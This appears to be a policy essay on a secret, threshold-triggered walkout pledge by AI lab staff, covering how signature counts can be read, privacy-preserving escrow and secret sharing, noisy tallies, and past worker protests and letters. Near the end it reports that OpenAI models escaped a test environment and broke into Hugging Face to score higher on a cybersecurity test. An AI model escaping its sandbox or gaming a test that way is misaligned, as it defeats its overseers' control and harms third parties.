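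Tracking the count over time doesn't solve this. The count would double to 112 if signing rates stayed constant and the share of staff who are worried rose from 20% to about 51%. It would also double if nobody changed their mind about AI but the signing rate among worried staff rose from 10% to 24%, perhaps because a respected colleague had signed.

The survey in the May proposal could supply the missing rate if it asked staff how worried they are and whether they would sign. Officials could then use the survey, rather than the tally, to estimate how many are worried. The tally would still show how many will accept some risk because of their worry, which is arguably what it measures best.

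Hiding the labs' names also hides the size of each lab's staff, which readers need to interpret the count. With 10% of worried staff and 1% of other staff signing, the 125 pledgers in the proposal's example would mean that about 13% of staff were worried if the lab were Anthropic, about 2% if it were OpenAI, and 81% if it were a lab of 1,500 people.

The site could publish percentages instead of counts, but not both, because anyone could then calculate the headcount and identify the lab. Pledgers also need to see how close the trigger is, so the threshold would have to be a percentage too, such as 5% of each lab's staff. This seems better than the draft's fixed N, which is a far larger share of a small lab's staff than of a large one's.

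An official might still act on a count she can't interpret. Rasmusen (1993) suggests that an uninformative message can lead a politician to take an issue more seriously and investigate it herself. A minister puzzled by 56 signatures could ask the lab's staff to testify. Protests can also change people's views rather than reveal them. Madestam et al. (2013), in *Do political protests matter?*, found that the Tea Party protests in the United States worked partly by influencing political views, and that each extra protester added more than one Republican vote. Whether officials would respond to a pledge in either way is an empirical question.

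### Low counts

People may take a low count as a sign that everyone else at the lab is content, and that inference can make sense in principle. *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995) treats abstentions, as well as actions, as information for the policymaker. But an abstention is informative only to the extent that a worried person would have signed.

Petition data suggest that not signing is normal. Of the 10,950 petitions that the UK government's site accepted in the 2015–2017 parliament, 64% drew fewer than 100 signatures, according to *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019). The ten largest collected 30% of all signatures. Some of the others were presumably about things few people cared about, but many people never see a given petition. If 60% of a lab's 2,000 staff were worried, and 10% of the worried and 1% of the rest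 would sign a pledge they knew about, the pledge would get 128 signatures if everyone heard about it but only 64 if half did. An official who knew those signing rates and assumed that everyone had heard would conclude from the 64 signatures that about 24% were worried.

Missing the threshold is even weaker evidence of reluctance to act than a low count. *Referenda and Commitment* gives an example in which a policymaker may choose a high policy only if support exceeds 85%. Even when the high policy is right, only about 60% of people receive evidence for it, so in a large population the vote almost always misses the cutoff. That 60% still reveals which policy is right. Similarly, if a pledge with a threshold of 100 fails with 98 signatures, the count is nearly as informative as 100 would have been. This is another reason to doubt the proposal's suggestion that an untriggered pledge would show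 that researchers are reluctant to act.

Reaching a threshold can also distort the count. After UK petitions passed the official threshold of 10,000 signatures, they gained fewer signatures than the earlier pattern would predict. The study suggests that campaigners may have eased off, or that people thought the petition had already succeeded. If a pledge stops at 103 signatures, that count may be weak evidence of how many more people would have signed.

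Organisers could make a low count easier to interpret by inviting staff who don't sign to give an anonymous reason. A tally of 27 doesn't distinguish staff who didn't sign because they aren't worried from those who feared losing their visas.

### What colleagues learn from the count

Researchers will also read the tally, and they may be wrong about what their colleagues think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure. If most of a lab's staff do this, each may think her own view is unusual, and her silence reinforces the same mistake in others. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), a LessWrong post, claims that many people who joined labs to make AI safer think the current race is unacceptably dangerous. It describes keeping quiet about this as a way to preserve their political capital.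 If that is right, even a modest tally could surprise them.

A private poll could correct the same mistake, but a public counter can also create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues that public ceremonies help people coordinate because they create this kind of knowledge. Suppose two engineers would each walk out if the other did. If each privately learns that the other is worried, each may still hesitate because she doesn't know whether the other has learned the same about her. If both read about these worries on a page they know the whole lab reads, each knows that the other has read it too.

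The proposal loses much of this benefit by hiding the labs' names. An engineer who sees "Org C: 125" learns that some lab has 125 pledgers, but not whether they are her colleagues. She might find out by signing, but the beliefs that most need correcting are those of people who haven't signed.

Publicity can also hurt the organisers by showing that support is lower than people thought. Little (2020), in *Communication Technology and Protest*, finds that making grievances against a regime more public has an ambiguous effect on protest, because people may learn that the regime is more popular than they thought. Similarly, a count of 56 pledges would discourage a researcher who expected 200 colleagues to sign, but encourage one who thought she was alone.

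Expecting a large turnout can make some people less willing to join a protest. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* describes two field experiments in Germany, in which supporters of a left-leaning and a right-leaning movement saw low or high official estimates of turnout. As the expected size of their own protest grew, people on the left became more willing to attend and people on the right became less willing. Ekmekci and Lauermann cite a 2019 field experiment by Cantoni and colleagues in which people were less likely to protest the more they believed others would. A rising count of pledges might persuade some researchers that it is safe to join and others that they aren't needed.

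## Collecting and counting pledges without exposing signers

The organisers of a pledge have to keep the signers' names secret for months or years, publish the number of signers in the meantime, and release all the names on the day the pledge triggers. At each stage, someone learns something about the signers that their employers might want to know.

### Proving where a signer works

The easiest way to check where a signer works is to email a code to her work address and ask her to type it into the site. She then has to trust the organisers with her name. Her employer may also find out that she contacted the pledge site, even if she never signs, because the company's mail server can log the message. A payslip, a photo of a staff badge or a short video call avoids that log, but a volunteer then sees her name and perhaps her face.

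Cryptography offers a more private check. Many companies' mail servers attach a digital signature to outgoing messages so that other servers can detect forgeries. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An engineer could run a program at home on an old message she had sent from her work address to her private account. The program would confirm that the company's signature is genuine and that the sender's address ends in the company's domain, and would produce a short proof of both. The site could check the proof without seeing the message or her address.

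Proof of a company email address doesn't show what the signer does, since a recruiter and an engineer who trains models have the same kind of address. Someone who left in March can also use a message from February unless the site requires a recent one. The site also has to stop people from signing twice. If it does this by storing a scrambled version of each address, the company can scramble every address in its staff directory the same way and look for matches, so the scrambling needs a secret key that the company can't get. If the proof hides the signer's name, the site has no name to publish when the pledge is triggered, so she would also have to hand over a sealed copy of her name.

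### Why a pledge can't delete its names

Open letters can limit the damage from a leak more simply. *We Will Not Be Divided*, a letter from AI company employees, promised to verify its signers, list them anonymously if they wished, and delete their details within 24 hours. This works for a petition because the organizers need a signer's identity only once, to check that the signer is real. If 600 people signed at a steady rate over 30 days, a thief who broke in on the last day would find about 20 names, whereas a pledge site would still hold all 600.

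The site could delete the names anyway and ask signers to come forward when the pledge took effect. But signers who had changed their minds could then keep quiet, because the site could no longer publish their names.

Just under a quarter of the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* are anonymous in the copy that akrolsmir saved, but their entries still show their employer, as in "Anonymous — Meta". This reveals little about who signed at a company as large as Meta, but it would reveal a lot at a start-up with 20 staff. The letter's impact also depended on the people who signed openly, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. "The names are the story", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A secret pledge can't benefit from well-known names until it triggers.

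### Information escrows

An information escrow is a service that holds a confidential statement and releases it only when a set condition is met. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes one for sexual harassment complaints. A victim deposits a complaint, and the escrow forwards it to the authorities only if somebody else complains about the same person, so nobody has to be the first to come forward. Ayres and Unkovic want the escrow to be legally separate from the employer, partly because nearly all employees have some right to see documents used in decisions about their jobs, and partly because an employer might pressure it to search the deposits for other things.

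An escrow can attract many deposits but produce few results. When Nebraska let people in money disputes deposit settlement offers in one, they deposited 252, but only one case settled that way. Ayres and Unkovic also simulated harassment complaints at a university, using guesses they had collected informally from professors and students. When release required two complaints about the same professor, 74% of the deposits were never matched, and when it required three, 97% were never matched. No professor in the simulation harassed more than four students, so the figures don't carry over to a lab with thousands of staff, but they show that even a slightly higher threshold can leave many more deposits unmatched.

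An escrow can also replace complaints that people would otherwise have made openly. In the simulation, it raised a harasser's chance of being investigated from 27% to 31% when one victim in ten would have complained directly, but lowered it slightly when seven in ten would have. An engineer who might have criticised her company in public could sign a secret pledge instead and feel that she had done her part. This is a drawback at the frontier labs, where many people are willing to speak. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the day after its launch. Organisers should probably present the pledge as an addition to public statements rather than a safer substitute for them.

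Callisto, an escrow for reports of sexual assault at universities, came into use after Ayres and Unkovic published their work. A user can choose to have her report released only if another user names the same person. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) reports that 13 universities with over 100,000 students had adopted Callisto, and that survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report the crime as those who didn't. Some of that difference may arise because survivors who look for a reporting website are already more likely to report.

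Signers who use a single escrow have to trust everyone who runs it and hope that nobody hacks, bribes or sues those people. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018) asks whether Callisto's administrators legally possess accounts that users have recorded but chosen not to report. A lab's lawyers might well ask the same about a pledge site's list. The paper's design runs the escrow inside a sealed area of a computer chip, which is meant to keep even the administrators out but requires users to trust the chip.

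### Splitting a name among several holders

Secret sharing removes the need to trust any one organisation. Suppose a signer's name, converted into a number, is 7. Her computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x

One organisation receives the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A line through only one of the points could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that a single share reveals nothing. To require more than two holders, they use a curve instead of a line.

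Arun and colleagues build an escrow for allegations on this principle. A user first proves who she is to all the holders and registers some one-time keys, of which each holder sees only a share. To file an allegation later, she connects through an anonymous network and uses one of these keys. The holders can tell that the key belongs to a registered user, but not which one. They store her text in encrypted form and divide the decryption key among themselves.

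To find matches, the holders jointly turn the hidden details of each allegation, such as the name of the accused and the type of crime, into a scrambled code. Identical codes mean matching allegations, and no minority of holders can compute the codes. Once enough allegations match, a majority of the holders combine their shares, decrypt the texts and look up who registered the keys.

Each user also chooses her own threshold. If three people make matching allegations with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5, nothing opens. If a fourth joins with a threshold of 3, the records with thresholds 2, 3 and 3 open together, and the one with 5 stays shut. A pledge site that let researchers set their own thresholds could use the same rule without anyone having to read the list. Ayres and Unkovic worried that users wouldn't understand why their record was still shut after their own threshold had been reached, which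 seems a fair objection. The May proposal's fixed N is easier to explain. It also makes matching trivial, because everyone signs the same statement and the holders only have to count valid pledges from each lab.

Registration is a weak point, since the holders know who has registered. If someone registers the day after an argument with her manager, a dishonest holder can guess why. Arun and colleagues suggest that everyone should register in advance, perhaps by being enrolled when they join their employer, and that the holders should file decoys at random times. Frontier labs are unlikely to enrol their staff in a scheme for walking out, so the organisers would have to persuade many people who had no immediate plan to sign to register. They would also have to mark the decoys in some hidden way that kept them out of the count.

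The mathematics also doesn't prevent a majority of the holders from opening the names before the trigger is met. Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of being hacked or corrupted while the pledge is open. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single escrow. But five charities in San Francisco that run the same software and are subject to the same courts may not be much safer than one. Arun and colleagues recommend spreading the holders across different countries and political systems.

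### Fake pledges

A company's security team could sign a pledge to find out who else had signed, and an outside activist might forge pledges to inflate the tally. According to Arun and colleagues, all escrows are open to this sort of probing. In their escrow for allegations, they tie every record to a real identity, so that fake accusers' names come out along with everyone else's. They also arrange the comparisons so that a fake accuser can detect only allegations that would open at the same time as the fake one. Someone who sets a threshold of 5,000 to avoid exposure therefore learns nothing about a genuine allegation with a threshold of 3.

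The risk of exposure deters fake signers of a pledge less than it deters fake harassment complaints. A harasser who accuses himself to find out whether others have complained could bring on the investigation he fears. An employee who signs on her company's instructions has nothing to fear from the company, and by the time her name comes out, so have the names of the genuine signers. The company also controls its email domain, so it could create 40 new addresses in an afternoon, and each would pass both an emailed-code check and a zero-knowledge proof.

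Requiring every lab to reach N gives some protection, because fake pledges at one lab can't trigger the walkout until all the others have reached the threshold. After that, 40 fakes could raise a lab's count from 60 to 100, and the 60 genuine signers would walk out believing that 40 more colleagues had joined them. So the site needs a second check that doesn't depend on the company, such as a record of published work or a video call. An auditor could check a random sample of 20 pledges and would see only those 20 names. If 25 of a lab's 125 pledges were fake, the sample would have less than a 1% chance of missing all of them.

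### What a tally gives away

A tally can expose signers even if nobody steals the list. Suppose a public table has a row for each lab, and one lab's row shows 124 pledges on Monday. On Tuesday, eight of its engineers meet to discuss a safety problem, and on Wednesday the row shows 125. A manager who knows which row belongs to the lab has eight suspects, or fewer if he knows what some of them think. If the row shows 132 instead, he may reasonably conclude that all eight signed.

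Hiding the labs' names gives only weak protection against this. *Pacing the Frontier* had 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta in akrolsmir's copy. If a pledge attracted people in the same proportions and its largest row had 125 signers, the next three would have about 77, 45 and 15, and anyone could match the rows to companies by comparing the two lists. Lab sizes also rule out some matches, since a row of 300 can't belong to a company with 250 employees.

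Events would confirm the guess. If one row had jumped by 20 in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while the others barely moved, most readers would have concluded that it was Anthropic's. Even if the site reshuffled the labels with every release, readers could easily follow a row that went from 98 to 101. Once they had identified a row, they would also know which company its earlier figures described.

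Signers should therefore assume that their employer knows which row is theirs. Hiding the labs' names also makes the tally much harder for officials and colleagues to interpret, so naming the labs and publishing only approximate counts to protect signers would probably be better.

### Four ways to blur a count

A site can publish less often (batching), round its counts, withhold small ones (a minimum cell size) or add random noise. The table applies each method to the row whose count rises from 124 to 125, assuming about 12 people at that lab sign each month.

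| Method | What readers see | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact daily count | 124, then 125 | None |
| Monthly batches | One change of about 12 | Out of date by up to a month, or about 12 signatures |
| Rounding to the nearest ten | 120, then 130 | Wrong by up to 5 |
| No row below 20 | 124, then 125 | None for this row, but small rows disappear |
| Random noise | For example 127, then 122 | Typically wrong by about 3 |

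Batching deals with the meeting most directly, because the new signature appears along with a month's worth of others and the manager can't tell which came from the week he cares about. All the labs' counts should come out on the same fixed date, because a release prompted by a change would reveal the timing. Batching doesn't help much in a month when only one person signs.

Rounding to the nearest ten hides nine single signatures out of ten, but the tenth makes the published count jump by ten. Rounding also fails against fake pledges. A company could add fakes one at a time until the published count moved from 120 to 130, and the company would then know that the unrounded count was exactly 125. If it could then withdraw one fake, the published count would fall back to 120, and the next genuine signature would return it to 130.

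A minimum cell size, below which the site withholds a lab's count, protects the first few signers. At a lab with two well-known critics, publishing a count of 2 could expose them both. But if only one lab's count is withheld and the site also publishes a total, readers can subtract the other counts to recover it. Withholding small counts also makes it harder for the pledge to get started, because cautious people who would join after ten others can't see that ten have joined.

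Random noise is the only one of the four with a precise guarantee. The usual version draws a number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides, and adds it to the true count. A privacy parameter, ε, sets the amount of noise. For a count that one person can change by at most 1, the standard deviation is

√2 / ε

which is about 2.8 when ε is 0.5. Roughly 95% of published figures will then be within 6 of the truth. In return, no published figure is more than 1.65 times as likely if a given engineer signed as it would be if she hadn't. A manager who thought there was a 50% chance that she had signed could raise his estimate to 62% at most. This holds even if he knows about every other pledge on the list, so planting fakes doesn't help him.

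For a single release, the added noise would hardly matter, because chance alone would typically move the counts in the earlier 2,000-person example by 7 to 11 signatures. But a tally is published repeatedly. If the site added fresh noise every day and the true count didn't change, anyone could average 30 days of figures and reduce the typical error to about 0.5. To keep the original guarantee over a whole year, a simple scheme has to divide ε among the releases. The standard deviation of the noise then rises to 11 with four releases a year and to 34 with twelve, which is too much for a row of 125.

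Quarterly releases with noise therefore look like the best choice if the organisers think a company might plant pledges. Monthly releases would provide most of the protection needed against a manager who only reads the website. Either way, the site should apply the trigger to the exact count. Pledgers would get a vaguer warning that the trigger was close, and the organisers couldn't fix this by privately sending them the true number, because anyone who had signed under false pretences would receive it too.

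### Withdrawing a pledge and leaving the company

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* would let people revoke their pledges if their circumstances changed. For escrowed harassment complaints, Ayres and Unkovic slightly favored barring withdrawal for a fixed period after a deposit. They feared that people would take a deposit less seriously if they could cancel it, and that some would deposit a complaint only to see whether it triggered a release, then remove it. They admitted that a ban might deter more people from depositing. Users could still turn an escrowed complaint into an open one at any time.

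Banning withdrawals seems too harsh, since a signer might fall ill or have a child. A notice period would be a reasonable compromise. If withdrawals took effect after 60 days, someone with a new baby could still leave the list, but someone who panicked when the count reached 95 would remain bound if the pledge triggered the following week. The delay would also slow down anyone adding and removing fake pledges to test the tally.

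The site must also check that a withdrawal request comes from the signer. She could prove this with a secret code she received when signing, which she shouldn't keep on a work laptop. Once the withdrawal takes effect, the holders should destroy their shares of her name, including backups, because a leaked list of former signers could harm the people on it almost as much as a leaked list of current signers.

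Leaving the company is riskier than signing because the employer knows the exact date. If an engineer's last day is Friday and the published count falls by one on Saturday, the company can be fairly sure that she had signed, and perhaps that her closest colleagues had too. Combining departures and new signatures into one net figure, published on the usual date, mostly solves this.

Many signers will forget to withdraw their pledges when they leave a lab. If 15% of a lab's staff left each year, about 19 of 125 pledgers would be gone after twelve months, and the lab's count would overstate the number who could still walk out. The site could make pledges expire after six months unless the signer proved again that she worked there. It should send reminders to a private address. Each renewal would repeat the risks of the first check, so a shorter period would keep the count more accurate but risk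 exposing signers more often.

### Releasing the names

Publication can't be undone. akrolsmir copied the *Pacing the Frontier* list on the day the letter came out, so removing a name from the site later would not remove it from the copy. Organisers therefore need to be certain that a pledge's condition has been met before they publish the names. A pause of a day or two would give an auditor time to check the final signatures for fakes and let the site warn signers that their names are about to be published. The site would have to stop accepting withdrawals during the pause, or signers would withdraw in response to the warning.

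Ayres and Unkovic discuss a gentler release in which the escrow only introduces the matched people to each other and lets them decide what to do. They rejected it for two reasons that also apply to a pledge. It would attract people who wanted to learn the others' names, and Ayres and Unkovic preferred to guarantee each person that the rest would follow through.

They also wanted the escrow to have discretion to hold back deposits made in bad faith. A pledge requires much less judgment than an allegation, since the escrow only has to check whether the signer exists and where she works. Wider discretion would be dangerous, because labs and possibly governments would put great pressure on the people holding the names to find a reason for delay when the release was due. With five holders and a majority rule, three who refused to combine their shares could stop the release, as could a court with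 authority over three of them.

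## What happened when AI workers made threats or published signature counts

No group of AI workers has yet combined a threshold with a sealed list of names. But AI researchers have boycotted a university, OpenAI's staff have threatened to quit, and employees at several companies have published counts of signatures. The boycott and the threat both got results within days. Most of the letters without a threat drew plenty of press coverage but had little effect on what companies did. There are only a few cases, and each outcome has other possible explanations.

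### Threats with a condition attached

In February 2018, KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, opened a research centre on military AI with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. In April, more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott in a letter they signed by name. They would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organised the letter. The president replied almost immediately that KAIST had no intention of building such weapons, and the researchers called off the boycott within about a week.

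Unlike a conditional pledge, which takes effect only when its condition is met, the boycott applied from the first day and ended with the president's assurance. Neither side had much to lose, because most of the signers probably had little to do with KAIST and the university may have had no plans for such weapons to give up. If it did have plans, outsiders would have struggled to check whether it had dropped them. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons were also due that month, which made it a bad time to be known for building them. The boycott probably led to the public promise, but there is little reason to think it changed the centre's research.

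The threat at OpenAI was far larger. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter saying they might resign and follow him to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, who had quit over the dismissal. The number of signatures rose from about 500 to more than 700, over 90% of the roughly 770 employees. Senior staff signed by name, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped remove Altman. Altman returned within days, but the new board kept one of the directors whose resignation the staff had demanded.

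Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, so employees could carry out their threat to leave without losing much money. Suppose leaving would have cost an engineer $300,000 without the offer and $30,000 with it. If she thought there was an even chance that she would have to leave, the offer cut her expected loss from signing from $150,000 to $15,000. She may even have stood to gain money by signing, because the board's decision had put in doubt an upcoming sale of employee shares that valued the company at around $86 billion.

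The board was also under other pressure. Investors wanted Altman back, Sutskever had changed his mind, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was offering to hire OpenAI's staff. Still, it is hard to see how the board could have held out for long if nine-tenths of the company had left, so the threat was probably a large part of why the board gave in.

A pledge to stop capability work might not have the same force. OpenAI's staff threatened to continue their work elsewhere under the same boss, which would have required little personal sacrifice. Someone who signed the May proposal couldn't accept a rival's offer to do the same work, because she would have promised to stop doing it. OpenAI has also grown. LinkedIn listed 10,473 OpenAI employees in July 2026, so a threat from the same share of staff would now need about 9,500 people.

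The Google DeepMind union vote of May 2026 apparently didn't lead to a similar threat. Andrias (2026), in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, links the vote to concern about supplying AI to militaries and doesn't mention a strike threat. According to a Guardian report quoted by Lovely, one worker was motivated by news that Google was close to a deal with the US defence department. Google announced that deal in April, so the vote came too late to stop it.

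HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* describes how Sofia Liguori, who worked on electrical grids at DeepMind, tried to stop work on her own. She helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's London office in February. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she began what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to stop working. She resigned in October, having concluded that petitions weren't enough. She said, "We should have gone on strike this year."

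A union drive at Meta's London office came closer to having a numeric trigger. An organiser told Bansal (2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*) that 500 sign-ups would be enough for the union to be recognised. Signing up is a fairly mild commitment, since joining a union doesn't oblige anyone to strike, but the drive shows that workers at a large AI company can understand and use a published threshold.

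### Letters about military contracts

Google's employees had a precedent from 2018, when thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. They circulated an open letter, challenged executives at company meetings and discussed other ways to protest, and Google eventually said it would not renew the contract. "It worked," Andrias writes. But the Pentagon still got the technology, because the data company Palantir took over the work, and the Pentagon has since used Anthropic's models through Maven, as Lovely points out.

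The next big letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, was circulated at both Google and OpenAI to try to deal with this problem. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, a label it had previously used only for firms tied to hostile governments. The worry was that Google and OpenAI would accept the terms Anthropic had rejected, so the letter asked their leaders to refuse them too.

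Lee (2026), a reporter at Business Insider, said on 26 February that the number of people signing the joint letter by Google and OpenAI employees was growing. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gave an interim count in its headline, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the number at almost 1,000. In May, Lovely reported nearly 1,000 signers from Google and over 100 from OpenAI. Signers could choose whether to publish their names.

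Those totals are small shares of each company. The French technology site Clubic reported that anyone with a verified Google or OpenAI email address could sign. Google's parent company employs roughly 190,000 people, so at most about 0.5% of them signed. OpenAI's total was about 1% of its July headcount, though the company was probably smaller in February. Former employees could also sign, so the true shares of current staff were lower.

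According to Clubic, the letter accused officials of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and said that this could work only if neither knew where the other stood. Supporters of conditional pledges would find this argument familiar. Staff at each company could learn from the letter what some of their counterparts thought. But the executives would make the decision, and they could learn very little from a list of employees about whether a rival's chief executive would hold out.

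OpenAI soon made its own deal with the Pentagon. It officially kept its restrictions on surveillance and weapons, though Clubic reported doubts about how well they would hold up if the law changed. The letter may have encouraged OpenAI to insist on those restrictions, or it may have made no difference, because Anthropic's refusal had already made the same two issues central to the negotiations.

In April, more than 600 Google employees, about 0.3% of the workforce, made a broader demand in a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. They wanted Google to reject all classified work, arguing that this was the only way to be sure of avoiding such uses. They threatened no consequences if Google refused. Google signed a classified contract the same month that made its AI available to the Pentagon for "any lawful use". SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services made similar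 agreements.

Lovely concludes that protests and open letters no longer work as they once did. That may be true, but the 2026 letters also asked for more. Dropping Maven meant giving up one contract, whereas the April letter asked Google to give up all classified work while six competitors accepted it. Anthropic's treatment had also shown that refusing could harm a company. Google had become less tolerant of protest too, and in 2024 it fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. A letter that succeeded in 2018 could therefore have failed in 2026 even if it was just as persuasive.

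More than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition that spring against the Model Capability Initiative, under which the company collects data on how employees use their computers and trains AI models on it, Bansal reports. Workers had put up flyers about it in at least five US offices. The petition had the biggest count at a single company that spring. It attracted more signatures than either of that year's letters about military work, perhaps because it concerned the signers' own computer use.

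### What the *Pacing the Frontier* count measured

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, backed *Pacing the Frontier*, the request for US help in pacing AI development, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Staff had circulated the request before its launch on 28 July 2026, Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

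The signature counts reflect that groundwork. The letter had 1,134 signers on the day it launched and 1,224 the day after. By early September it had 1,386, including Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who gave the count in a post that thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. More than four-fifths of them had signed by the end of the first day.

The count is therefore a poor measure of how opinion changed afterwards. Over the next two months, more AI companies disclosed security incidents, a researcher's resignation made international news and lab staff publicly discussed human extinction, yet the total rose by only about 250. Most of the willing people the organisers could reach had probably signed by the end of July. On a pledge site with a live tally, signatures could likewise surge at launch and then nearly level off, leading readers to conclude wrongly that concern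 was not growing.

Wang guessed that the 1,386 signers made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, which would mean the labs employed only 14,000 to 17,000 people. According to the LinkedIn figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone employed 26,259, which would put the signers' share at about 5%. Even that is too high, because the signers also included people at Meta, at smaller companies and in parts of Google outside DeepMind, such as a security chief in its cloud business.

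Some signers also didn't do technical work. The list that akrolsmir copied includes a recruiter, a content producer and a salesperson for public-sector customers. They may well be worried, but they couldn't slow a model's development by walking out. thezvi suspects the organisers focused on senior people, and says that far more than 4% of the field's biggest names signed, which would matter more for a walkout than the overall share.

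Of the first 1,134 signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, far more than the company's share of the workforce. Its chief executive and several of its founders had signed, and the company publicly supported the letter, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was hardly defying the company. The higher rate could mean that Anthropic's staff are more worried, or only that they found it easier to sign.

The number of signers from each company depends heavily on what the letter asks. *We Will Not Be Divided* had nearly ten times as many signers from Google as from OpenAI, while *Pacing the Frontier* had 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google on its first day. Someone judging which company's staff were more worried about AI would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which letter they used.

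The signers also disagreed about what should happen next. One OpenAI employee wrote that she was not in favour of stopping, while her colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Both could sign because the letter called only for the option to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, complained that the letter played down the danger. Officials would have learned more about each signer's views from a more strongly worded letter, but fewer people would have signed it.

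The figures are also discouraging for the May proposal. Its trigger depends on the smallest count among seven labs, and here the smallest of the four large groups of signers was Meta's, with 62. Only 18 signers came from any other employer, and thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Chinese researchers had no particular reason to sign a request to the US government, so their absence means little. But even a threshold of 100 at each of the four American labs with many signers would not have been met on the first day, although signers gave up very little and the news could hardly have been more favourable.

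### The letter and the Hugging Face breach

The news was favourable to the letter because one week earlier, on 21 July, OpenAI had revealed that its models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nearly every account of the letter mentioned this. According to Metz and Ghaffary, new calls for curbs on AI had followed the disclosure before the letter came out.

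The breach probably helped to recruit signers, some of whom mentioned recent events in their comments, but it is unlikely to have been the reason for the letter. The text is about AI systems automating AI research, doesn't mention Hugging Face, and closely resembles Anthropic's 4 June call for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous work. A letter written in response to the breach would presumably have included more about security.

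The count most clearly affected press coverage. The Next Web and Fortune put the number of signers in their headlines, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that agreement among so many rivals' employees was "striking". Some readers also treated the count as evidence, which is the response sought in the May proposal. thezvi reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, revised his published probabilities for several possible AI futures, largely in response to the letter. But Kokotajlo and thezvi were already worried about AI, so their reactions are little guide to how a sceptical official would respond.

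The companies' endorsements are weaker evidence. OpenAI said it believed the world would at some point need to pace AI development, and Anthropic said its own research supported that view. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company that helps write a petition and then endorses it hasn't necessarily changed its mind. It may have wanted the government to act, since a rule for everyone would spare it from slowing down alone.

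Anthropic's later conduct gives some reason for doubt. In December, Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* accused the company of quietly circulating a draft federal law that would make it very hard for the government to halt the training of a dangerous model. The Commerce Secretary would have to prove to a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and any order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. If this is accurate, Anthropic asked for tools to pace frontier AI development in July, and by the end of the year was promoting a law under which officials could rarely halt training. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because the July letter asked for international tools and didn't say who should be able to use them.

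OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training during the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, says they did so partly in response to the letter, but Altman said at the time that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause. The breach seems the better explanation, since the pauses gave the companies time to investigate models that had taken unauthorised actions, and the letter hadn't asked anyone to stop. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

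The White House was already involved when the letter came out. The administration had spent two months restricting the release of new models, including suspending two of Anthropic's for several weeks. Altman said the day after the launch that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. At the end of September, OpenAI and other AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the president. The accord was with American companies, whereas the letter had asked for an international effort, and by then the breach, later incidents and a public resignation had all added to the pressure. The letter may have contributed, but these events can be explained without it.

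Some officials found the researchers' growing influence irritating. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that policymakers were frustrated with companies that alternately opposed and supported regulation. A source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. A published count can therefore lead officials to take the staff more seriously and their employer less seriously.

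### One resignation in September

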